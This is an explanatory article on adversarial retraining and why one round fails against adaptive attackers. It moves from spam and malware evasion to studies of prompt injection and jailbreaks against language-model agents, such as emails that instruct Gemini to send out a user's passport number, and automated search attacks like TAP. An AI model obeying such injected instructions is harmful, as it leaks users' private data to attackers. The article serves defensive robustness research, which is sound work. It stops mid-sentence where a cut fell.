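# Why one round of adversarial retraining fails against adaptive attackers, and how much attack coverage is needed

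## Retraining a model on the attacks that fooled it

Adversarial retraining is a way to defend a machine-learning model against people who try to fool it. The defender collects inputs that fooled the model, labels them correctly, adds them to the training data and trains the model again. Engineers have tried this on spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. It usually stops the attacks that were added to the training data, but an attacker who searches for new ones against the retrained model often still succeeds.

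The attacks here are evasion attacks, in which someone changes an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the model or its training data. The changed input is called an adversarial example.

### A spam filter and the words that get past it

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two common types of spam filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. These filters give each word a weight, positive if the word points to spam and negative if it points to legitimate mail. They block a message if its words' weights add up to more than a threshold. A spammer can't easily drop the sales pitch, but can leave it unchanged and add harmless words with negative weights until the total falls below the threshold.

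The spammer can find those words by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek's search starts by swapping words in and out of a legitimate message until the filter only just blocks it. It then adds dictionary words to that message one at a time, and any word that gets the message through is a good word. They tested this on a naive Bayes filter, which weights each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. About 3,000 test messages produced a list of good words, and adding 59 of them got half of the blocked spam through. A search that also ranked the words by weight took about 62,000 test messages and reduced the number of words needed to 29. A spammer who sent no test messages, and only compared public samples of spam with ordinary English text, could get the same result with 112 words.

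Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters. They took 10,000 newer messages, disguised the spam in one half with words from their lists, added that half to the training data with extra weight, and tested on the other half. Before retraining, the attack had cut the amount of spam that the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%, depending on the filter and the word list. After retraining, the filters blocked within 1.5% of the amount they had blocked before any attack. But the disguised spam in the test used the same word lists, which the search had produced against the old filters. Lowd and Meek did not repeat the search against the retrained filters, so the test doesn't show whether new word lists would fool them. They say that the value of retraining depends on whether the filter or the spammer adapts faster, and that they "assume (and hope!)" it is the filter.

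### What the attacker may do, and how to count success

A claim that a model resists attack means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what they know and how much effort they can put in. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, adds the attacker's goal. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has no use for making a harmless program look malicious. The limits on what the attacker may change depend on the domain. For images, researchers usually allow any change that stays within a small distance of the original, for instance one that changes no pixel's value by more than $\epsilon$. For malware, the changed program must still do its damage.

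The attack surface is the set of all inputs an attacker can produce under the threat model, and it is usually enormous. Lowd and Meek's dictionary had 23,000 words. If a spammer may add any 30 of them to a message, there are roughly $10^{98}$ ways to disguise it.

A white-box attacker can see inside the model, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Lowd and Meek's spammer is a black-box attacker who sees only the verdict. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

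The most important distinction here is between static and adaptive attacks. An attacker fixes a static attack before seeing the defended model, but designs or optimises an adaptive attack against that model. Replaying the old word list against the retrained filter is a static attack, while running a new word search on that filter would be adaptive. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, and later work supports this view. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which had already passed some kind of adaptive test by their inventors. They got past all thirteen by tailoring the attacks more carefully.

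Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, and it should be reported with a limit on the attacker's effort. In *REPLICANT*, a study of Android malware detectors, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measure the share of malicious apps that get past the detector within twenty queries. The limit can change the result a lot. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test on a language model that reads security logs and decides which alerts to close. A second model, acting as the intruder, wrote text into the log fields that an intruder controls, saw only the verdict, and tried again. Such text is called a prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in content that a language model reads and intended to make it act against its user. Of the 27 real attacks that the log reader had not dismissed without injected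 text, the intruder got 22% closed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. More attempts don't always help, though. When the stronger Gemini 4 read the logs, the intruder got 17% closed at the first attempt and no more in the next three.

### Three ways to retrain

The three procedures below all attack the current model and then train it on the examples the attack found. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) presents these as two alternating steps. The procedures differ in how often they run the attack step. Below, $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

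One-shot adversarial retraining runs the attack once:

1. Train a model on ordinary data. Call its parameters $\theta_0$.
2. Attack $\theta_0$ and keep the inputs that fool it.
3. Add those inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data.
4. Retrain once to get $\theta_1$, and put $\theta_1$ to use.

Every attack in the training data is an attack on $\theta_0$. The first person to attack $\theta_1$ may well be a real attacker.

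Iterated adversarial retraining repeats the cycle:

1. Start from $\theta_0$, with the round number $r = 0$.
2. Attack $\theta_r$ and keep the inputs that fool it.
3. Add them to the training data and retrain to get $\theta_{r+1}$.
4. Raise $r$ by one and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out or the attacks stop working.

In each round, the attacks target the latest finished model, and the set of attacks stays fixed while the next model trains. The training data should keep the attacks from earlier rounds. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) simulated a repeated contest between a spammer and a spam filter that learned each time from only the latest batch of mail. Words that the spammer had just overused stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again. As a result, the filter's performance kept swinging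 between two values.

The stopping rule can also mislead, because a defender whose search is too weak may stop finding attacks while the model is still vulnerable. McFadden and colleagues ran fifteen rounds and trained a fresh attacker against the current detector in each. With a fixed amount of attacker training, the number of new adversarial examples collapsed after five rounds. When they doubled that training every five rounds, the attackers kept finding new examples through all fifteen.

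In-loop adversarial training moves the attack inside training itself:

1. Start from some parameters $\theta$.
2. Draw a small batch of training examples.
3. For each example, search for the allowed change that does the most harm to the model as it stands now.
4. Take one training step on the changed examples, with or without the originals.
5. Go back to step 2 and compute new attacks.

If each training step generates attacks against the model's current parameters, the attacks are never more than one step out of date. This takes more computation, since a training run has many thousands of steps and each one must include an attack.

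### The objective that retraining stands in for

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what a defender would ideally solve:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\bigr], \qquad\text{where}\quad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The quantity $W$ is the worst-case loss on a single input $x$ with correct label $y$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes that the threat model allows. The loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ measures how wrong the model with parameters $\theta$ is on the changed input. The inner maximum, $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}$, picks the allowed change that makes this loss as large as possible, which is the attacker's job. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ averages the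 worst-case loss over input-label pairs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of data that the model will meet. The outer minimum, $\min_{\theta}$, picks the parameters that make this average as small as possible, which is the defender's job. If the defender could get the average down to nearly zero, almost no allowed change would fool the model, whatever method the attacker used to find it.

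For a neural network, nobody can in general compute the inner maximum exactly, so an attack algorithm has to approximate it. One-shot retraining goes further and takes the maximum out of the problem. The defender has $n$ training examples and computes, for each example $i$, a harmful change $\delta_i^{(0)}$ against the old parameters $\theta_0$. Leaving aside the ordinary training data, retraining then solves

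$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i^{(0)},\, y_i)$$

The changes $\delta_i^{(0)}$ no longer depend on $\theta$. They are a fixed list. Since each one is just a single member of $\mathcal{S}$, its loss can never exceed the loss from the worst member:

$$L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i^{(0)},\, y_i)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

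So one-shot retraining reduces a lower bound on the quantity the defender cares about. The two sides are equal at $\theta_0$ if the attack was perfect, but retraining moves the parameters away from $\theta_0$, and nothing in the procedure then keeps the right-hand side low.

Suppose a spam filter gives a sales pitch a score of +1.0 and blocks anything above 0. The spammer may add one of two harmless words, "meeting" with weight −1.5 or "seminar" with weight −1.4. The best attack on this filter is "meeting", which lowers the score to −0.5, so every disguised message on the defender's list contains "meeting". Retraining raises the weight of "meeting" to 0, and the filter now blocks everything on the list. But the spammer can add "seminar" instead, which lowers the score to −0.4 and gets the message through, so the worst case has barely changed even though the loss on the list is almost zero.

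In-loop training avoids this by recomputing $\delta$ before each step. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem from optimisation, which implies that a small training step that lowers the loss on the worst change for the current parameters also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold for neural networks, because the loss has kinks and attacks find only approximately the worst change, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss under attack fall steadily in their experiments. The theorem supports only the first small step of one-shot retraining, and only the first small step of each round of iterated retraining.

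### Where the methods came from

In early work on spam, Dalvi and colleagues modelled filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary (2004), and Lowd and Meek studied word attacks (2005). Other researchers took up malware. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that barely visible changes to an image could alter a neural network's answer, and they named such inputs "adversarial examples". They also trained a small digit classifier on a pool of these examples, repeatedly replacing part of the pool with new ones, but their attack was slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient calculation and shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This was fast enough to compute new attacks throughout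 training. Mądry and colleagues replaced the single shift with many smaller ones and supplied the min-max objective, a form that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. All three image papers generated new attacks during training instead of using a fixed set.

### Two questions about coverage

One round of retraining also falls short against real models and real searches, where there are far more than two words to choose from. In a recent example, *NetGuise* (2026), a tool disguises internet traffic to get it past a censor's classifier. After the censor retrained the classifier on the disguised traffic, the tool's designers retrained the tool against the new classifier, and it found new disguises. The censor's gain from retraining shrank from 19.6% in the first round to 3.3% in the fourth.

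The second question is how much coverage would be enough, where coverage means how much of the attack surface the training attacks represent. One measure is the number of examples, but this can understate the protection that each example gives. A few thousand disguised messages are a tiny fraction of the $10^{98}$ possible disguises, but a filter that has corrected the weight of one word is safer against every message that contains it, so a list of all the good words might be enough in a single round. The other measure is the number of attack families, which are groups of attacks that work in the same way even if their surface details differ. Adding harmless words is one family. Misspelling suspicious words ("vi@gra") is another, and any amount of training on added words may leave the filter vulnerable to it. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, warns that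 adversarial training may protect less well when the attack at the time of use differs from the one in training. The defender can measure how much less by testing on a held-out attack, a family kept out of the training data.

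## Why an attacker who adapts finds what one round missed

Retraining on a list of attacks lowers the model's average loss on that list. The attacker needs only one input that works against the retrained model, and can start looking for it after retraining ends.

Machine learning usually copes well with new examples when they come from roughly the same source as the training data, as when a spam filter trained on last month's mail is used on this month's. Attacks, however, come from a search, and what the search finds depends on the model under attack. Write $Q(\theta)$ for the distribution of attacks that a search against model $\theta$ finds. One-shot retraining uses a sample of $Q(\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is the old model. The retrained model $\theta_1$ may do very well on fresh samples of $Q(\theta_0)$, which is the kind of success Lowd and Meek measured when they trained on one half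 of their disguised spam and tested on the other. But the next attacker draws from $Q(\theta_1)$. A search against $\theta_1$ discards every input that $\theta_1$ gets right, so it returns only attacks that the retraining missed.

### A detector with twelve weak points

Suppose a malware detector adds up weights for a program's features and flags any program that scores above 0. One piece of malware scores 2.5. The attacker can't remove its malicious features, but can add any of 12 harmless ones, each of which lowers the score by 1. Adding two lowers the score to 0.5, so the detector still flags the malware. Adding any three lowers it to −0.5, so the malware gets through, and there are 220 ways to choose three features from 12.

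The defender catches one of these disguised programs and retrains the detector on it. Suppose the retraining neutralises the three features that the program used, so that they no longer lower the score. The old disguise stops working, but the attacker has nine other features to choose from. If the same thing happens again in each round, the contest goes like this:

| Rounds of retraining | Features that still work | Sets of three that still evade |
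|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 220 |
| 1 | 9 | 84 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

After three rounds, every attack on the defender's list fails, and only one of the original 220 sets still works. A tester who tried 100 of the 220 at random would miss it more often than not. An attacker can avoid guessing by adding all 12 features at once, which gets the malware through as long as three of them still work. This attack therefore succeeds on the first try after one, two or three rounds. To stop evasion, the defender must neutralise 10 of the 12 features, because the remaining two can't bring the score below 0.5.

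Assuming that retraining neutralises all three features is generous to the defender, because retraining only has to raise the caught program's score above 0. Shrinking the three weights from −1 to −0.8 would do that, since 2.5 − 2.4 = 0.1. The attacker could then get through with one of the weakened features and two new ones.

One round of retraining could have been enough if the defender had trained on the strongest attack, the malware with all 12 features added. Suppose retraining had raised that example's score above 0 and left none of the 12 weights positive. Leaving out some of the features could not then lower the score, so the detector would also have flagged every other disguise. Training on whichever attack happens to turn up doesn't guarantee this.

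### Ten attack families and the attacker's choice

Suppose a defender tests a retrained model on $n$ kinds of attack, and kind $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. Test reports usually give the average, while an attacker who knows which kind works best gets the maximum:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad p_{\max} = \max_i\, p_i \;\le\; n\,\bar{p}$$

The average limits the maximum only through the inequality on the right, which is a weak bound when $n$ is large. If 1,000 attacks have an average success rate of 0.1%, one of them may always work while the other 999 never do.

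In a second invented example, each of ten attack families succeeds 60% of the time before retraining. After retraining, eight of them succeed 2% of the time and the other two are unaffected. The average success rate across the ten families falls from 60% to 13.6%, but an attacker who uses either of the two unaffected families still succeeds 60% of the time.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

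$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.6$ and three tries, this comes to 93.6%. An attacker who doesn't know which families survived can try each of the ten once and get through with probability $1 - 0.98^8 \times 0.4^2$, or about 86%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that ignores one injected instruction will probably ignore a close copy of it. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card, or published safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Independent attempts would have reached 79% after only eight, so repeated attempts raised the success rate substantially, but far more slowly than the formula predicts. With extra safeguards switched on, the figure after 200 attempts was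 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without the extra safeguards.

### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to one-shot retraining on a commercial language model. The Google DeepMind team tested Gemini as an agent, meaning a model that uses tools such as email and calendars on someone's behalf. In a typical test, the user asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker has sent. Text in that email tells the model to send the attacker the user's passport number, which appears earlier in the conversation.

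The attacker knows neither the number nor the conversation, so they practise on invented conversations until a single text works on many of them, then send the victim only that text. The attacker may need thousands of queries to prepare the attack and only one to carry it out. The success rates below are the share of unseen conversations in which the best text gave the attacker the private data.

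Shi and colleagues searched for such texts in three ways:

- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** uses an attacker model to write variants in ordinary language. It scores each one by how close Gemini's output comes to the action that the attacker wants, and develops the promising ones further.
- **Actor-Critic** uses one model to propose texts and another to suggest improvements. Its guide is the probability that Gemini assigns to the wanted action.
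- **Beam Search** starts from a blunt request and appends random tokens, which are short pieces of text. It keeps the tokens that raise the same probability.

In every setting, at least one of the three attacks produced a text that worked on more than 70% of conversations with undefended Gemini 2.0. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

To train the next model, the researchers first generated conversations with a wide range of tools, topics and private details. They ran the three searches on these conversations, then had a language model adapt the successful texts to new situations, which produced many thousands of working attacks. To get a correct response to each attack, they added to the conversation a warning against revealing private information, and kept Gemini's response if the attack failed. A classifier then removed responses that neglected the user's request.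 The researchers fine-tuned an existing model by training it further on the remaining pairs of attack and response. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and needs no example responses. The training data included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool.

The first test replayed old attacks. Shi and colleagues had 1,799 prompts containing texts that they had optimised against Gemini 2.0, and the prompts used five tools that were absent from the new training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran the three searches again, this time against Gemini 2.5 itself, with a passport number as the target:

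| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Averaged over the whole table, the attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, so the training helped even against attackers who adapt. But an attacker can choose the search that works best, and in the calendar scenario the best of the three still succeeded almost 95% of the time, even though their average fell from 98% to 51%. TAP also found its best text with fewer queries, taking 2,160 in both scenarios, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 against Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues write that without these new searches they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 was.

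TAP succeeded even though the training data contained attacks from all three searches and so covered its family. The calendar tool's absence from training explains at most part of this, since TAP also succeeded more than half the time with the email tool, which the training included. A family such as "persuasive text written by a language model" is so broad that thousands of examples may still leave much of it uncovered.

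Beam Search, on the other hand, nearly stopped working. Strings of random tokens look unlike anything in a normal email, so a model may easily learn to reject them. It is also possible that the retrained model gives the action the attacker wants a tiny probability whatever tokens the search adds. The search would then have no useful way to rank strings, and could miss one that works. The success rates fit both explanations.

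It is hard to tell how much of the change came from training on attacks, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's much greater capability probably explains part of TAP's continued success. They had seen before that models which follow instructions better can be easier to attack. If so, the training helped more than the table suggests. The result on the 1,799 old prompts, however, may overstate the training's effect. An attack tuned to one model often works less well on another, so some of the fall from 92% to 18% might have happened without any training on attacks. Separating these effects would require a version of Gemini 2.5 trained the same way but without the attack data.

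In one comparison, a simple warning worked better than adversarial training. When the retrieved text was followed by an instruction not to reveal private information, adaptive TAP attacks in the calendar scenario succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training, and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which had it. But users sometimes want an agent to share private information, and the researchers suspect that the warning would work less well against more complicated attacks than it did in their simple test. They recommend several layers of defence and run their attacks continuously against new versions of Gemini.

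### Twelve defences under renewed attack

The Gemini researchers tested their own company's model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes a broader test, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 existing defences. Some of these were meant to stop prompt injections and others to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that a user writes to make a model break its own safety rules. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero.

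Each automated attack repeatedly proposed inputs, scored them by the target's response and used the best ones to improve the next proposals. One version used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model on its own successes and failures. Another used a language model to rewrite earlier inputs, while a second model graded the results from 1 to 10. This version, which Nasr and colleagues call the search attack, could send up to 800 queries per case.

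Three of the 12 defences train the model on attacks their designers generated with fixed rules and optimisation. StruQ is meant to stop injected text from making a model print a phrase the attacker chose. The reinforcement-learning attack beat it in every case Nasr and colleagues tried. The same method succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. The third, MetaSecAlign, protects agents. Its designers reported a 2% success rate for the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while some of the data it reads contains injections. The search attack raised this to 96%.

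MetaSecAlign also allows a cleaner comparison than Gemini, because it is a fine-tuned version of a public model, Llama 3.3 70B, and Nasr and colleagues attacked both on the same 80 cases:

| Model | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The static attack here is a single template, which is why the figure for MetaSecAlign differs from the 2% its designers reported. Training on attacks cut the static attack's success rate to a seventh of what it had been, but hardly changed how often a persistent attacker succeeded. That attacker did need about two and a half times as many queries, which would matter to someone who can send only ten or twenty but mostly not to someone who can send a hundred.

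Nasr and colleagues explain the three failures by analogy with image classifiers. They write that training on a fixed set of attacks computed in advance "does not generalize and quickly fails under adaptive attacks". Only in-loop adversarial training, which generates fresh attacks at every training step, has produced meaningful robustness, and then only to the kinds of attack used in the loop. They add that public sets of attacks on language models are small, so a model can overfit to them, and that a real attacker can try something that isn't in any of them. Their experiments directly support the claim that training on fixed attacks fails. For the claim that in-loop training works better, they rely on the image research, because none of the three defences used it and they had no such language model to compare.

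These attackers had a lot of resources. The reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample while it updated the attacker model, and for some defences it also used the target's internal probabilities, which an ordinary user would never see. The attacker model also had the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Nasr and colleagues say they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A success rate of 96% therefore doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed against a deployed system that limits queries and watches for suspicious ones. Still, the search attack took a median of only 37 queries, and most of its successful runs levelled off after 100 to 200.

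The human part of the study shows that a low average success rate can be misleading. More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, writing injections and watching the agent respond. Most of their submissions failed. Against a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, between 0.2% and 12% succeeded, depending on the model. Yet at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attack had tried, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. Counting hundreds of people as a single attacker favours the humans, but of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best also did better than the search, with 75%. The other two did worse.

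### Static and adaptive rates side by side

Later studies have repeated the comparison on newer models and with other attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to directly testing one-shot retraining in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They trained an attacker model against Qwen3-4B, a small public language model, added the attacker's successful injections to a set of static ones, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the combined set. A new search against the retrained model succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the same kind of search before retraining. On static attacks left out of the training data, the success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%.

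Since the model was the same before and after, the fall in attack success can't come from a change in general capability, as it could with Gemini. One round reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 57.5% to 40.0%. The remaining attacks worked partly because the generated injections had settled on two templates. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because He and colleagues ran their adaptive tests on only 40 cases, so the improvement amounts to seven cases.

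The same researchers compared static and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences. For each defence, they took the success rate of the most successful attack of each type. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. The choice of cases may explain some of the gap, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks ran on 40 that the researchers had picked for being vulnerable.

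Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, avoided this problem by running both kinds of attack on the same 1,024 tasks. Most of them work at Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine and browser, and they collected most of their prompt injections from real websites. They first showed each injection to an agent exactly as they had found it. If it failed, one model worked out why and another rewrote it, for up to 64 attempts in total:

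| Agent | Injection as found | Within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

The static rates are all low, as expected for text that wasn't written to target these agents. More importantly, they give the wrong ranking. Kimi K2 looks safer than Claude Sonnet 5 in the first column but is about three times as easy to attack in the second.

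The success rate also depends heavily on the attacker's goal. The adapted injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 40.6% of tasks when the goal was only to change the agent's answer, but on 7.9% when the agent had to change something in an application, such as a file or a message. A single success rate averages over both goals and attacks, and an attacker chooses both. Because Chen and colleagues compared finished products, their results don't show how much any developer's training on attacks contributed.

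Jailbreaks follow a similar pattern. AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests. Static tricks, such as writing the request in code or splitting it into pieces, worked at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model. Attacks that reworded the request after each refusal accounted for almost all the confirmed jailbreaks, and the strongest of them got past Opus 4.8 about 11% of the time. When these attacks succeeded, they usually did so within the first one or two rewordings. Further attempts added little, so in this case the attacker had to adapt to the model's refusals but did not need many attempts.

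### When the adaptive test is too weak

A search that finds nothing may have been too weak, as McFadden and colleagues found with their malware detectors. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem repeatedly in the thirteen defences they broke. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. In other cases, the attack maximised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search would not have produced an adversarial example. The attacks that Tramèr and colleagues used instead needed no new techniques and were simpler than the originals.

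A weak attack does more damage when a defender also trains on it. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image then alter which outputs are kept, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker trying to work out how to change each pixel. A standard attack on such a network often fails even though adversarial examples exist, so adversarial training with this attack mostly uses images that don't fool the network. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

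Searches against language models can go wrong in a similar way. Before they retrained Gemini, Shi and colleagues tested eight external defences for Gemini 2.0 with the three searches described above. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks optimised against the defended model did at least as well as attacks optimised against the undefended one. In the other eight, the old attacks did better. They suspect that those defences gave the search a poor signal but left the model vulnerable. A defender should therefore run both types of attack and judge the defence by whichever does better, because a new search that does worse than the old attacks has missed attacks that work.

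*RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, reports an extreme case. It tested the method with a published adaptive attack that learns from its successes, but the attack never succeeded against most of the defended models, so it had nothing to learn from and could not improve. The paper therefore claims robustness only to static attacks and warns that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

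Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack tailored to it. Language models have since automated part of that tailoring. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models, after its latest ones began passing the usual robustness tests too easily for the results to be informative. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. The attacker succeeded 13% of the time with 150 queries and 34% with its full budget.

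## Image classifiers: one attack step, or new attacks throughout training

A weak search for attacks undermines adversarial training as well as adversarial testing. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers, where an attacker who can see inside the model can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. The experiments below show that training attacks need to be both strong and up to date.

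Most of them use one of two collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as "cat" and "ship". ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack changes them. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually write the limit $\epsilon$ as a fraction of 255, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ means no pixel value may change by more than 8.

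### FGSM and PGD

As a formula, the single shift of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function reduces this to +1 if the loss rises and −1 if it falls.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient before each one:

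$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Bigl(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limits, and a tester can run it from several starting points and keep the most harmful result.

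Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values 100 and 200, and $\epsilon$ is 8. At the original image, the loss rises if the first pixel gets brighter or the second gets darker. FGSM takes a single step, to 108 and 192. PGD with a step size of 2, starting from the original image, moves to 102 and 198 and recalculates the gradient. Suppose that from here on the loss rises when either pixel gets brighter. Three more steps lead to 108 and 204. The next would give 110 and 206, but the projection returns the first pixel to 108. One more step gives 108 and 208. FGSM moved the second pixel to the wrong end of its range because it used only the gradient at the original image, and the gradient changed direction further away.

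If the loss were linear throughout the allowed range of changes to an image, FGSM would find the worst change. How well it works therefore depends on how close to linear the loss is near each image, and training can change that.

### One attack step and one round of retraining

"One-step adversarial training" sounds like one-shot adversarial retraining, but it means something else. "One-step" describes how the attack searches, while "one-shot" describes how often the defender runs it:

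| Attack | Run once, against the old model | Run at every training step, against the current model |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One-shot retraining with a weak attack | One-step adversarial training |
| PGD | One-shot retraining with a strong attack | PGD adversarial training |

In the failures described next, the researchers recomputed the attacks throughout training, so the failures resulted from weak search rather than outdated attacks. A defender who runs FGSM once and retrains once has both problems.

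### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a large network on ImageNet with one-step attacks, replacing half of each 32-image batch with attacks on the current network. They drew a random $\epsilon$ of up to 16 pixel values for each image, because networks trained with a single $\epsilon$ became robust only to that value.

When they used FGSM, the network classified 76.6% of unchanged test images correctly, and 88.7% of images that FGSM had changed by 8. Kurakin and colleagues say the network did better on the attacked images because FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the change. The change is simple and predictable, so the network can learn to work out the label from it. They call this label leaking. They also checked the digit classifier from the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM and found that it leaked 79 labels in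 10,000, too few for anyone to have noticed.

Their remedy was a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability, without using the correct label. With this attack in training and testing, accuracy was higher on unchanged images (77.3%) than on changed ones (73.4%), which is more plausible than the reverse. The explanation may be incomplete, though. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack didn't use the correct label, and argues that leaking is a natural result of training on one-step attacks, because this training makes those attacks less effective.

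Stopping the leak did not make the network robust. These are the accuracies that Kurakin and colleagues measured with $\epsilon = 16$, using attacks that push towards the least likely class:

| Attack on the test images | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| 20 steps | 0.7% | 1.5% |

They also tried training on multi-step attacks but gained nothing from it, and suggested that this might take much larger networks.

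### Gradient masking

A year later, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined the same network to find out what it had learned. One-step adversarial training solves

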